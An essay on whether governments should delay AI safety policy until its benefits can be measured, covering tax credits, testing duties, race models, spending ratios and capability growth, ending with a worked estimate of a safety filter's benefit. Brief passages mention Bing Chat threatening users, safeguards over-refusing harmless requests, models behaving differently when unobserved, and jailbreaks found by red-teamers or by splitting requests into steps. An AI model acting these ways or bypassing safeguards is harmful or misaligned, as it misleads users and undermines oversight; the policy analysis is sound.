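# Whether to delay AI safety policy until its benefits can be measured better

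## The dispute over acting before safety benefits can be measured

AI safety policy means the laws, subsidies and official standards that governments use to try to make artificial intelligence less likely to cause harm. A government can reward developers for studying how their systems fail, require them to test a system before they sell it, or forbid some uses. The debate is mostly about general-purpose AI, which can do many tasks, such as writing, programming and operating a computer, and especially about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time.

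Nobody can yet measure precisely how much harm a particular intervention prevents. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, calls the resulting problem the *evidence dilemma*. AI capabilities grow quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Governments that act early may entrench useless or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed in the meantime. The report recommends no policy, but many researchers, lawyers and investors have taken positions on which mistake is worse.

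### What a safety policy buys

A *safety measure* is anything people do to make AI systems less likely to cause harm, such as safety research, testing, safeguards or monitoring. Its *safety benefit* is the harm it prevents. *Capability development* is work that makes AI systems able to do more, whether or not it also makes them safer. The *default* is what firms, markets and existing laws will do without new policy. *Calibration* is how closely the strength of an incentive or limit matches the safety benefit it should produce.

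In its simplest form, the safety benefit of a measure is the expected loss it prevents, *p* × *r* × *L*, where *p* is the probability of catastrophe without the measure, *r* is the fraction by which the measure cuts that probability, and *L* is the loss a catastrophe would cause. People who disagree about both *p* and *r* can still agree about the benefit. If one person puts *p* at 10 per cent and *r* at 5 per cent, and another puts *p* at 1 per cent and *r* at 50 per cent, both expect the measure to lower the chance of catastrophe by half a percentage point. The fraction *r* can also be negative, for instance if a rule drives development towards less careful firms, in which case a larger *p* makes the rule worse.

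Public argument tends to treat evidence that AI is dangerous as evidence that a given rule would help. These are separate questions, and the evidence on both is patchy. Bengio and colleagues find robust data on harms from AI-generated media and on software vulnerabilities, but only modelling, laboratory studies and theory on dangers that future capabilities might bring. On the effects of safety measures, they report that safeguards have become harder to break, though users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or splitting it into steps. They also report that a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict its risk in the world.

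Some sceptics doubt *r* much more than *p*. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a post on the blog Strange Loop Canon, concedes that some critics of AI safety argue in bad faith, but asks what the proposed rules would accomplish, including what purpose mandatory adversarial testing serves and how anyone would measure bias. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) finds the same gap in proposals to slow frontier development. A short delay adds a lot of safety if safety research is productive, but meeting the same limit on danger can take years of delay if the research is weak, and the regulator has to write the rules before learning which is true.

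### A tax credit and a duty to test

Two proposals illustrate the problem. The first is a tax credit for safety research, which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted Congress to include in the 2025 budget package (Axios, *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation*, 2025). Under the group's design, described in Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives*, developers of frontier models would receive a 25 per cent credit on spending in eight areas, from defences against attack to research on keeping AI systems in line with human values. To qualify, a developer would have to spend more than it did the year before, publish its findings and maintain a public plan for handling dangerous capabilities. The legal scholars Eyal-Cohen and Arbel defend a credit in *Racing to Safety* (2026), arguing that it makes safety research profitable without making capability research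 unprofitable, which matters to a government that thinks it is in a race with China.

Haykel's worked example shows how soon calibration becomes a problem. A fictional developer spends $40 million on qualifying research, and Haykel treats 25 per cent of that, $10 million, as income exempt from tax. At the federal corporate rate of 21 per cent, the exemption is worth $2.1 million, whereas an ordinary credit would take the full $10 million off the tax bill. The value of the incentive therefore varies almost fivefold depending on how it is drafted, even before anyone considers how much harm the research prevents.

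The other proposal is a duty to test models before release. In 2026 OpenAI published a framework for governing frontier AI, and eight days later Anthropic proposed a testing regime modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, found that OpenAI's draft went into far more detail on legal structure, especially on federal law overriding state law, than on how to measure danger, where to set the thresholds and who would do the assessing. A testing duty depends on those details. Without them, a regulator could hold back a harmless model or approve a dangerous one, and might not find out which it had done.

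### The case for a high bar

In September 2024, days before California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier model safety, seventeen academics published a short statement of principle, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They argued that "highly committal policy" should rest on evidence of risk that meets a high standard, but defined neither the policy nor the standard. They also called for scientific understanding of the risks and of how to mitigate them, which covers both *p* and *r*, but the high standard applies only to evidence of risk. A rule aimed at a well-documented danger could therefore meet the standard even if it did nothing to reduce that danger.

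They also recommended studying *marginal risk*, the risk AI adds to what existing technologies, such as search engines, already make possible. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that policy should depart from existing regulation only once the marginal risks are understood. He defined marginal risk more strictly, as a new class of risk that demands a fundamental shift in policy, so a large increase in ordinary fraud would count under the academics' definition but perhaps not under his. He pointed out that models many times more powerful than GPT-2, which critics had once called too dangerous to release, had been in use for years with minimal effect on security threats.

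That factual premise is now dated. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They also report that criminal and state-linked groups now use AI in cyberattacks. The added risk is still hard to measure because nobody knows how much practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, hold back would-be attackers. Fortune (2024) reported that Casado told an audience, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias".

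Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, July 2024) that nobody can justify an estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity. Insurers estimate car accidents from the records of similar drivers. Scientists estimate large asteroid impacts by extrapolating from thousands of small ones, guided by physics. Extinction by AI has no comparable past cases and no such theory, so estimates rest on judgment, and judgments differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent and the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38 per cent, even after the two groups had spent months trying to persuade each other.

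Forecasters' track records cannot settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows every true probability and another who does too but never gives a probability below 1 per cent. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Telling the two apart under a standard scoring rule would take something like a hundred million forecasts.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development but favour policies that help on balance "even if the risk is negligible". A tax credit for research might pass that test if the research also makes products more reliable. A power to block releases would be much less likely to pass.

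### The case for acting anyway

Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, answers them directly in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). He points out that governments already regulate climate change, pandemics and genetic modification, even though they can only estimate the risks. When a technology carries a real chance of catastrophe, he argues, they should choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. He also argues that the estimates have a basis, because an extinction scenario can be broken into parts: someone builds a system more capable than people, it fails to share human goals, and the less capable species dies out. In his view, each part has precedents, and a forecaster can multiply the probabilities.

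Multiplying the parts gives the argument some structure but not much precision. If each of three parts could lie anywhere between 10 and 50 per cent, the product could lie anywhere between 0.1 and 12.5 per cent. That is a more than hundredfold range, about as large as the disagreement Narayanan and Kapoor complain about. Tokson's argument can tolerate this imprecision because it only needs *p* to be more than trivial. The argument is weaker on *r*, because Tokson assumes that the regulation in question would reduce the risk, which is what sceptics of particular rules want to see shown.

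Another objection is that the existing evidence is a skewed sample, as Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. Companies disclose selectively. Microsoft, for example, never published an explanation of why Bing Chat, its 2023 web assistant, sometimes threatened users. Researchers study what they can measure, so a model's openly prejudiced statements get more attention than its subtler associations. An unprecedented disaster leaves no data until it happens. The newsletter Transformer made this last point in 2024, writing that ideally nobody will ever have direct evidence of an AI catastrophe. Requiring the same high standard of evidence for every risk would therefore make it hardest to act on the risks that firms conceal or laboratories cannot reproduce.

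Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can justify postponing limits on what developers may build or release, but they think it is also a reason to regulate how developers work and what they document. They also object that the 2024 statement did not list the company ties of five of its seventeen signatories, including a vice president at Meta. This is a fair complaint about disclosure, but it does not weaken the argument for a high bar for evidence.

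### Policy as a source of evidence

In their 2024 statement, Bommasani and colleagues did more than call for delay. They suggested a registry of capable models, early-warning tests, reporting of harmful incidents, and a blueprint matching possible conditions to policy responses. Casper and colleagues replied that the statement gave regulators no specific role in most of these proposals. In July 2025, many of the same academics, with several new co-authors, published a successor to the 2024 statement in the journal *Science*, which Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* introduced to a wider public. The new article gave tasks to governments: they should encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor systems in use, protect outside researchers from legal threats, and help scientists reach consensus.

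So the people who asked for a high standard of evidence in 2024 were, within a year, asking for policy that produces evidence, and many of the policies they listed are also on Casper and colleagues' list. What counts as evidence has also broadened. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) includes modelling, simulation and adversarial testing alongside observed harm. Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor were all in the writing group for the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they plan to measure progress towards automating AI research to get early warning of its effects.

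The convergence has limits. Casado's firm still wants any new law to define marginal risks clearly, according to a16z's *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used*. Kapoor and his co-authors emphasize society's resilience to AI, and treat slowing development as at best a way to buy time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in 2026 for starting with transparency laws and adding firmer rules later if the evidence they yield justifies them. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* objected that Amodei also expects powerful AI within a year or two, which leaves little time to phase in policy. Anthropic's own proposal for a testing regime goes beyond transparency.

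### Facts, values and the burden of proof

The remaining dispute is partly factual, including how quickly useful evidence will arrive, how well safety research works, and whether restricting developers lowers or raises the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor say restrictions would probably raise it. A commenter on their essay asked how they could be confident of that when they consider estimates of the risk itself so unreliable. Another commenter argued that measurement faces a more basic problem. Policymakers need to know what an intervention changes, but they have no clear example of AI development without safety work, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of normal product development. Better research could narrow these disputes, though not necessarily in time to inform policy.

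No research would settle how much liberty and lost benefit a lower chance of disaster is worth. Two people could agree on the exact values of *p* and *r* and still disagree about this. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson replies that following this principle would invalidate a great deal of existing law.

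The dispute is also about who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor call this burden "asymmetric", meaning that whoever wants to restrict freedom must justify the risk estimate behind the restriction. Casado likewise puts the burden on anyone who would depart from current rules. Both treat the default as needing no defence. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel disagree, according to Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed an earlier paper of theirs. They argue that waiting for perfect measurement favours capability development over safety. By their account, AI laboratories invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe. A government that declines to act leaves that ratio to the market, and it is not obvious why only the people who want to change it should have to justify their position.

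## Working out what happens while policy waits

The claim that waiting favours capability development rests on four premises. First, developers keep most of the gain from a more capable system, while other people bear much of the harm if it goes wrong. Second, governments already subsidize research without asking whether it makes systems stronger or safer. Third, capability grows during the wait. Fourth, firms, investors and users come to depend on what developers have built by then, so a late restriction disrupts more than an early one. If all this is true, a government that postpones a safety policy leaves the rewards for capability in place and adds nothing comparable for safety.

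Defenders of waiting reply that firms have their own reasons to make AI safe, and that courts and regulators keep working in the meantime. Some of the premises also have much more evidence behind them than others.

### Private gains and shared losses

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel describe a market failure in which AI labs collect the rewards of powerful systems while everyone shares the worst risks, including malicious use and loss of human control. This raises the question of why developers wouldn't slow down for fear of a catastrophe that would harm them too.

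*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides its limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which slows it down but lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe ("doom" in the paper). In the model, as more firms enter, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

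They also find that firms may keep racing even when they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Suppose, in a simplified example with invented numbers, that the winner gains 100 if there is no catastrophe, every firm loses 50 if there is one, whether or not it raced, and the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent. With four equally matched firms, each expects to gain 20 from the race (a quarter of 80) and lose 10 to the risk, for a net gain of 10. With ten firms, each expects to gain 8 and lose 10, so all of them would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out alone gives up the expected gain of 8 and still faces the expected loss of 10, because the others carry on. In this example, firms break even when there are eight of them and expect a net loss when there are more. In the full model, extra firms also raise the chance of catastrophe, so adding firms leaves each one worse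 off than it does here.

The expected loss of 10 is the same whether the firm races or quits, so it doesn't affect the decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the same result in a different model of the race. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that since a catastrophe would hit firms anyway, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This would explain why some AI executives warn about the technology while spending billions on it, and why a firm might sincerely want rules that bind its rivals too. In the model, if a firm can credibly promise to go slower and spend more on safety, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off.

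The idea that competition leads firms to underinvest in safety is well established in theory. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) calls the effect familiar and cites 2016 work by Armstrong and colleagues on how the value of arriving first weakens the incentive to be careful. But models differ on what firms do when the danger is high. The same paper describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. In that model, firms can race indefinitely when the risk is low but not when it is high, although they find it harder to hold back when they can hide their capabilities from each other.

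The number of firms at which racing becomes self-defeating also depends on the size of the prize, the chance of catastrophe and other factors that are at least as hard to measure as the benefit of a safety measure. So the model gives a coherent reason to expect too little safety from a race, but it doesn't show how far short the actual industry falls. It also assumes that everything a firm puts into safety slows it down, which is often untrue.

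### What the spending ratios rest on

If incentives are this lopsided, budgets should reflect it, and the ratio from Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, tens or hundreds to one, suggests that they do. An earlier draft of their article, whose abstract appears in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* (2025), called investment in safety "anemic". A range that wide gives only orders of magnitude, and even those depend heavily on what is counted.

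An imaginary developer spends $1 billion on researchers and $9 billion on computing. Its safety researchers receive $100 million of the salaries and use 1 per cent of the computing, worth $90 million. The ratio of capability spending to safety spending is 9 to 1 if only salaries count, and about 52 to 1 if computing counts too. If $800 million of the remaining spending goes to training the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, and that training counts as safety, the ratio falls back to about 9 to 1. All three ratios come from the same accounts. Leaving out the safety team's computing and adding the cost of new data centres to the capability side could produce a ratio in the hundreds.

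Staff figures from inside a lab are more concrete, though they measure something different. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the documented workweeks that its researchers spent on safety and alignment (keeping AI systems in line with human intentions) rose by 77 per cent between January and September 2026. Safety and alignment gained more workweeks than any other major research area at the company. The increase came from new hires and transfers from other work, and growth picked up after the company responded to a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A lab can therefore shift work towards safety without a new law, at least after something has gone wrong. But the percentage rise doesn't show what share of total research time went to safety, and workweeks leave out computing, which is where most of the money in the example above went.

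Even an accurate ratio would not show that safety is neglected, since a building's owner can spend far more on construction than on fire alarms and still have enough alarms. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) starts instead from what the risk costs. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's economic output per head. That is the value of removing the whole risk, and almost any plausible safety budget looks small beside it. Spending that removes only a thousandth of the risk is worth a thousandth as much. The right amount to spend therefore depends on *r*, the fraction by which a measure cuts the risk, which cannot be worked out by comparing budgets.

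The ratios do support the more modest conclusion that anything that raises capability and safety budgets by the same proportion adds more money to capability. Under any of the definitions above, developers spend several times more on making systems capable than on making them safe.

### The subsidies already in place

American tax law has been enlarging research budgets for decades. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026) describes research as the type of investment that the federal tax code favours most. Most of this favourable treatment comes from two provisions. *Expensing* lets a company deduct the full cost of research from its taxable income in the year it spends the money, instead of spreading the deduction over several years. The *research credit* reduces the company's tax bill by a percentage of its qualifying research spending.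 The headline rates are 20 or 14 per cent, depending on the method a company chooses, but both methods apply only to spending above a base amount, and the average effective rate is about 8.2 per cent.

Expensing and the credit together turn a tax into a subsidy. The Service estimates that a new investment with no corporate tax benefits faces an effective tax rate of 27.2 per cent. Expensing lowers the rate to 7.8 per cent, and adding the credit lowers it to minus 30.3 per cent. Compared with expensing alone, the credit raises research spending by 8.6 to 34.3 per cent, depending on how strongly companies respond to lower costs.

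Neither provision mentions capability. The credit covers types of cost, such as researchers' wages, supplies and contract research, so in principle a safety researcher's salary qualifies for the same credit as anyone else's. But the effect depends on how the company already divides its research spending. If a developer spends $95 million on capability research and $5 million on safety research, an effective credit of 8.2 per cent pays about $7.8 million for capability and $0.4 million for safety. If both budgets then grow by 8.6 per cent, the ratio stays at 19 to 1, but the gap widens from $90 million to nearly $98 million.

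It is harder to say whether that makes anyone less safe. If the danger depends on the ratio, a proportional subsidy doesn't change it. If the danger depends on how capable systems become before safety research catches up, the subsidy may increase it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward. They find that in a market with few firms it can also lower the chance that AGI ends badly, because firms then have room to spend on both speed and safety, but that in a crowded market it raises that chance. Jensen (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, finds that subsidizing a much more safety-conscious developer often improves safety, while subsidizing one that is only somewhat more careful can often do harm.

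Other details weaken the premise. The credit generally excludes equipment and buildings, which account for a large part of what frontier AI costs, although companies can expense equipment. A company that owes too little tax to use the whole credit at once can carry the rest forward for up to 20 years. There is also a good reason for the credit. The Congressional Research Service reports that research typically returns two to four times as much to society as to the firm that pays for it, and calculates that the credit's effective rate should rise to 14 or 21 per cent. It also notes that rivals racing to make the same discovery can together spend too much. Because its averages cover research of every kind, we can't tell from them whether frontier AI is such an exception.

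The subsidies show that what happens by default is partly a product of policy. Congress created the research tax credit as a temporary measure in 1981 and made it permanent in 2015, without any estimate of how it would affect the balance between AI capability and AI safety.

### What a year adds to capability

The best-known measure of growth in AI capabilities comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time people took. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons currently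 double about every 3.6 months, with the best public models reaching up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

If the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will double about 3.3 times in a year, which multiplies it by about 10. A one-year wait would then take it from 27 hours to about 270, or from between three and four working days to nearly seven working weeks. A six-month wait would multiply it by a little over three.

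A time horizon is easy to misread. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can run unattended. The human baseline is someone new to a project, who works more slowly than an experienced employee. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents do worse on messier ones.

People now dispute how much worse AI agents do on real work than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compared METR's benchmark trend with data on real work inside AI companies. Naam found that agents could complete tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with 80% reliability, while benchmark projections implied tasks 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because reliability on real work has grown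 much more slowly than the benchmark trend.

OpenAI's figures still show fast growth at lower reliability. Between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Since the agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, the task length they could handle at a fixed success rate at least doubled in seven months, equivalent to a factor of three or more over a year. During a year's wait, the length of tasks that agents can handle in work of this kind seems likely to grow between threefold and tenfold, provided that nobody needs them to be very reliable.

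The pace could also change during the wait. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI speeds up the company's own research. They concluded that progress there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the study, argues that if such acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Even without compounding, if the doubling time fell once from 3.6 to 1.8 months halfway through a one-year wait, the time horizon would grow 32-fold instead of tenfold.

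Other readings of the evidence are less dramatic. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI documents an earlier speed-up that began around 2024, but warns that it may not extend much beyond programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

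### From longer tasks to greater danger

If the length of tasks AI systems can complete grows tenfold during a year's wait, the probability of catastrophe could rise by much more than tenfold, rise slightly, or even fall, depending on the danger. Some dangers have thresholds. If a cyberattack takes a skilled person six weeks, a system limited to three-day tasks may add almost nothing to the danger, while one that can manage seven-week tasks may add a great deal. Other dangers depend on things that task length hardly affects, such as access to laboratory materials. Defenders also get the stronger systems, which could reduce some risks.

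The growth figures are a better guide to how quickly evidence goes out of date than to how dangerous AI systems are. On METR's trend, a study that takes a year describes a system with a tenth of the time horizon of those in use when the results appear. The tests used to measure AI systems also become inadequate as the systems improve. In May 2026 METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because its tasks were too short, and by November Kinniment and colleagues needed harder ones. People who propose waiting for better measurement assume that it will improve faster than AI systems do, and METR's experience in 2026 gives only mixed support for that.

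Waiting also doesn't guarantee that evidence will reach the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable commercial concern, but it makes waiting for the data difficult, because the facts that would best show how fast AI is advancing are also the ones a competitor could use to advance faster. Mother Jones notes that outside evaluators' access still depends on company policy.

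### Dependence on what developers have built

The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres and chips in the hope that METR's curve will keep rising. The article suggests it may be only a slight exaggeration to say the chart is holding up the global stock market. A restriction that would have affected a few laboratories some years ago could now affect pension funds.

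Users have become attached too. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. In separate questions, the median answers were 30 per cent of their team's computing power and 40 per cent of its staff. These answers are hypothetical and come from people whose employer makes the agents, but the researchers' actual use also suggests attachment. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October, 62 per cent more than in September.

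Early restrictions are not necessarily better. People depend on these systems largely because they are useful, so part of the harm of a late restriction is the loss of real benefits, and an early restriction would have prevented those benefits from arising. Dependence does make a decision harder to reverse, which matters most for limits on what developers may build or release. A duty to report accidents costs roughly the same whenever it begins, and delaying it does not create much opposition. This premise has the least evidence of the four, though it is hard to think of an industry that became easier to restrict as it grew.

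### Reasons for firms to invest in safety anyway

Customers do not want a chatbot that insults them or invents a refund policy, so a developer can charge more for a reliable system. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes how far such market incentives lead companies to invest in safety. In its setup, one provider trains a language model and several competing firms pay to use it. For example, travel agencies might use it to answer customers' questions. If the model gives bad advice, the agency is fined or loses reputation. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for more safety training to reduce such accidents.

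An agency keeps paying until the next piece of training data costs more than the accidents it prevents. The amount of safety data it wants is

*k* = (*βbA* / *λ*)^(1/(1+*β*)),

where *b* is the penalty the firm suffers when safety training is inadequate, *A* is how much its profits depend on its costs, *λ* is the price of a unit of data, and *β* is how quickly accidents decline as data accumulates. When *β* is 1, the formula becomes the square root of *bA*/*λ*, and quadrupling the penalty doubles the amount of safety data.

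Competition among the agencies helps, because a safer agency has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. Each agency therefore generally spends more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profits. An agency bears the cost of its own accidents, but in the AGI race the loss from a catastrophe falls on every firm alike, so competition has nearly the opposite effect.

The result is less reassuring about frontier developers, the companies at the centre of the policy debate. They are in the position of Tsoy's provider, which may invest too little because it has to bargain over fees and the agencies keep part of the gain from its safety work. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risk and concentrates on smaller, more predictable errors. This omission matters because the formula suggests that if a harm costs the firm nothing, *b* is zero and the firm buys no protection against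 it.

Volvo is a favourite example of safety that sells, and AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* tells how the carmaker bet on safety while its competitors pursued horsepower, and became one of the best-known brands in the world. But a seat belt protects the person who buys the car. A safeguard that stops a stranger from using a model to attack a hospital does nothing for the ordinary subscriber, who may notice it only when the model refuses a harmless request. (AI Frontiers tells the story to argue for government incentives, such as tax credits for safety research, and says that American AI still needs its Volvo moment.)

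Another reply is that safety and capability are often the same work. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests uses much the same methods as training it to follow instructions, and an agent that does what its user meant is both safer and more useful. To the extent that this is true, the spending ratios exaggerate the neglect of safety, and the race model overstates its central trade-off. Subsidies for safety research would also speed up capability, which complicates the case for them. The overlap is probably greatest for everyday reliability. It is smaller for work that customers never see, such as checking whether a model behaves differently when it believes nobody is watching.

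Stronger models might also speed up safety research, in which case waiting would let a government buy more safety for the same money. OpenAI's agents already succeed at 79 per cent of tasks that involve monitoring a training run, so some of the labour in safety research is surely getting cheaper. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems in its November tests, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI currently helps most where success is easy to check, and AI safety is hard in large part because success is difficult to check. If that pattern lasts, AI will speed up capability research more than safety research while governments wait. It may not last, since models have overcome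 many earlier weaknesses within a year or two.

Finally, existing laws still apply while a new policy waits. By January 2026, Kodama, Chen and Xu of METR had written a guide for lab staff to the frontier AI rules in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union. Negligence and consumer protection law also apply to AI companies. In Tsoy's terms, fines raise *b* and so raise investment in safety. This reply is strong when the harm is moderate and a court can trace it to a company. It is weaker for a catastrophe, because a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns, and a developer that expects to go bankrupt either way has no further reason to make the disaster smaller.

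### The form of the argument that survives

The evidence does not support the sweeping version of the argument, that every month of delay makes AI more dangerous. That version relies on spending ratios to measure neglect and task length to measure risk, and it leaves out the safety work that firms do for their own reasons.

A narrower version of the argument holds up much better. Developers have an incentive to prevent harms that would bring them lost customers, fines or lawsuits, and for those harms a government can often reasonably wait to see how well the incentive works. They have much less incentive to prevent harms that are too large or too widely shared for anyone to make developers pay for them. For these harms, waiting leaves a subsidized race in place while AI systems become several times more capable each year, at least on the tasks that evaluators can measure. Keeping the current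 rules should then require the same justification as any other policy, which makes it hard to maintain Casado's view that only departures from those rules need defending.

The argument shows that waiting has a downside, but not that any particular tax credit or testing duty would have a smaller one. Someone could accept every step and still reject both proposals because they think *r* is close to zero.

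## Estimating how much a safety measure reduces harm

A sceptic who puts *r* close to zero is making a factual claim, and the claim is easier to check in pieces. Take a filter that stops a chatbot from helping with cyberattacks. The harm it prevents in a year depends on how many attacks people would otherwise carry out with the chatbot, what share of them the filter stops, how much damage each would have done, and how much of that damage happens anyway because the attackers switch to another tool. The safety benefit is the product

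*n* × *s* × *h* × (1 − *d*),

where *n* is the number of attacks a year without the filter, *s* is the share it stops, *h* is the average harm from an attack, and *d* is the share of the stopped harm that moves elsewhere. The fraction *r* in the earlier formula is *s* × (1 − *d*), so a filter that never fails still achieves nothing if every attacker has an equally good alternative. If attackers move to something more destructive, *d* exceeds 1 and the filter does harm.

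The same chain applies to AI agents that misbehave without any attacker. Here *n* counts the times an agent would do something harmful, and harm "moves" when the agent carries on in a way nobody notices.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

| Link | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks a year without the filter (*n*) | 50 | 200 | 800 |
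| Share the filter stops (*s*) | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| Harm per attack (*h*) | $0.5 million | $2 million | $8 million |
| Share of stopped harm that does not move elsewhere (1 − *d*) | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Safety benefit per year | $2.5 million | $120 million | $5.8 billion |

For each link, the low and high figures are within a factor of four of the central one, but the low and high benefits differ by a factor of about 2,300. That range is too wide, because the true values for the four links are unlikely to be all low or all high. If the errors are independent, and each link's range has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value, the benefit has a 90 per cent chance of being between roughly $14 million and $1 billion. This calculation also assumes that twice the central figure is as likely as half of it. The resulting range is still 70-fold, but it can be enough for a decision, because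 a filter that costs $5 million a year is worth having at any benefit in that range.

Better measurement narrows the estimate much more at some links than at others. Knowing *s* exactly would shrink the 70-fold range only to about 64-fold, while knowing *n* exactly would shrink it to about 25-fold. These figures depend on the invented ranges, but the pattern is plausible because a laboratory can test a filter thousands of times, while nobody has a list of would-be attackers.

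Averages can also mislead. Suppose 180 of the 200 attackers are amateurs who would each do $0.2 million of damage, and 20 are professionals who would each do $18.2 million. If the filter stops 117 amateurs and 3 professionals, it still stops 60 per cent of attacks, and the average harm per attack is still $2 million. But after half the stopped harm moves elsewhere, the benefit is $39 million instead of the $120 million calculated from averages. The people most able to cause a disaster are probably also the best at getting past safeguards, so an estimate based on averages will tend to be too high.

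### How often a safeguard works

Much of the published evidence concerns *s*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has red-teamers who look for universal jailbreaks, which are general ways round a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose roughly 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But every system they tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass.

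Hours of expert effort are hard to convert into a share of attacks stopped. If finding a jailbreak used to take 10 minutes, a 40-fold increase raises that to almost seven hours. That probably deters most casual users, but a criminal group can pay someone to work on it for a week. So *s* could be high against the amateurs in the example and low against the professionals. Once anyone publishes the method, though, everybody else may be able to copy it in minutes.

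A result for one model also does not necessarily carry over to the next. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's safety documentation for those two models, in which the company reports that resistance to jailbreaks had worsened and that it responded by adjusting what the models refuse.

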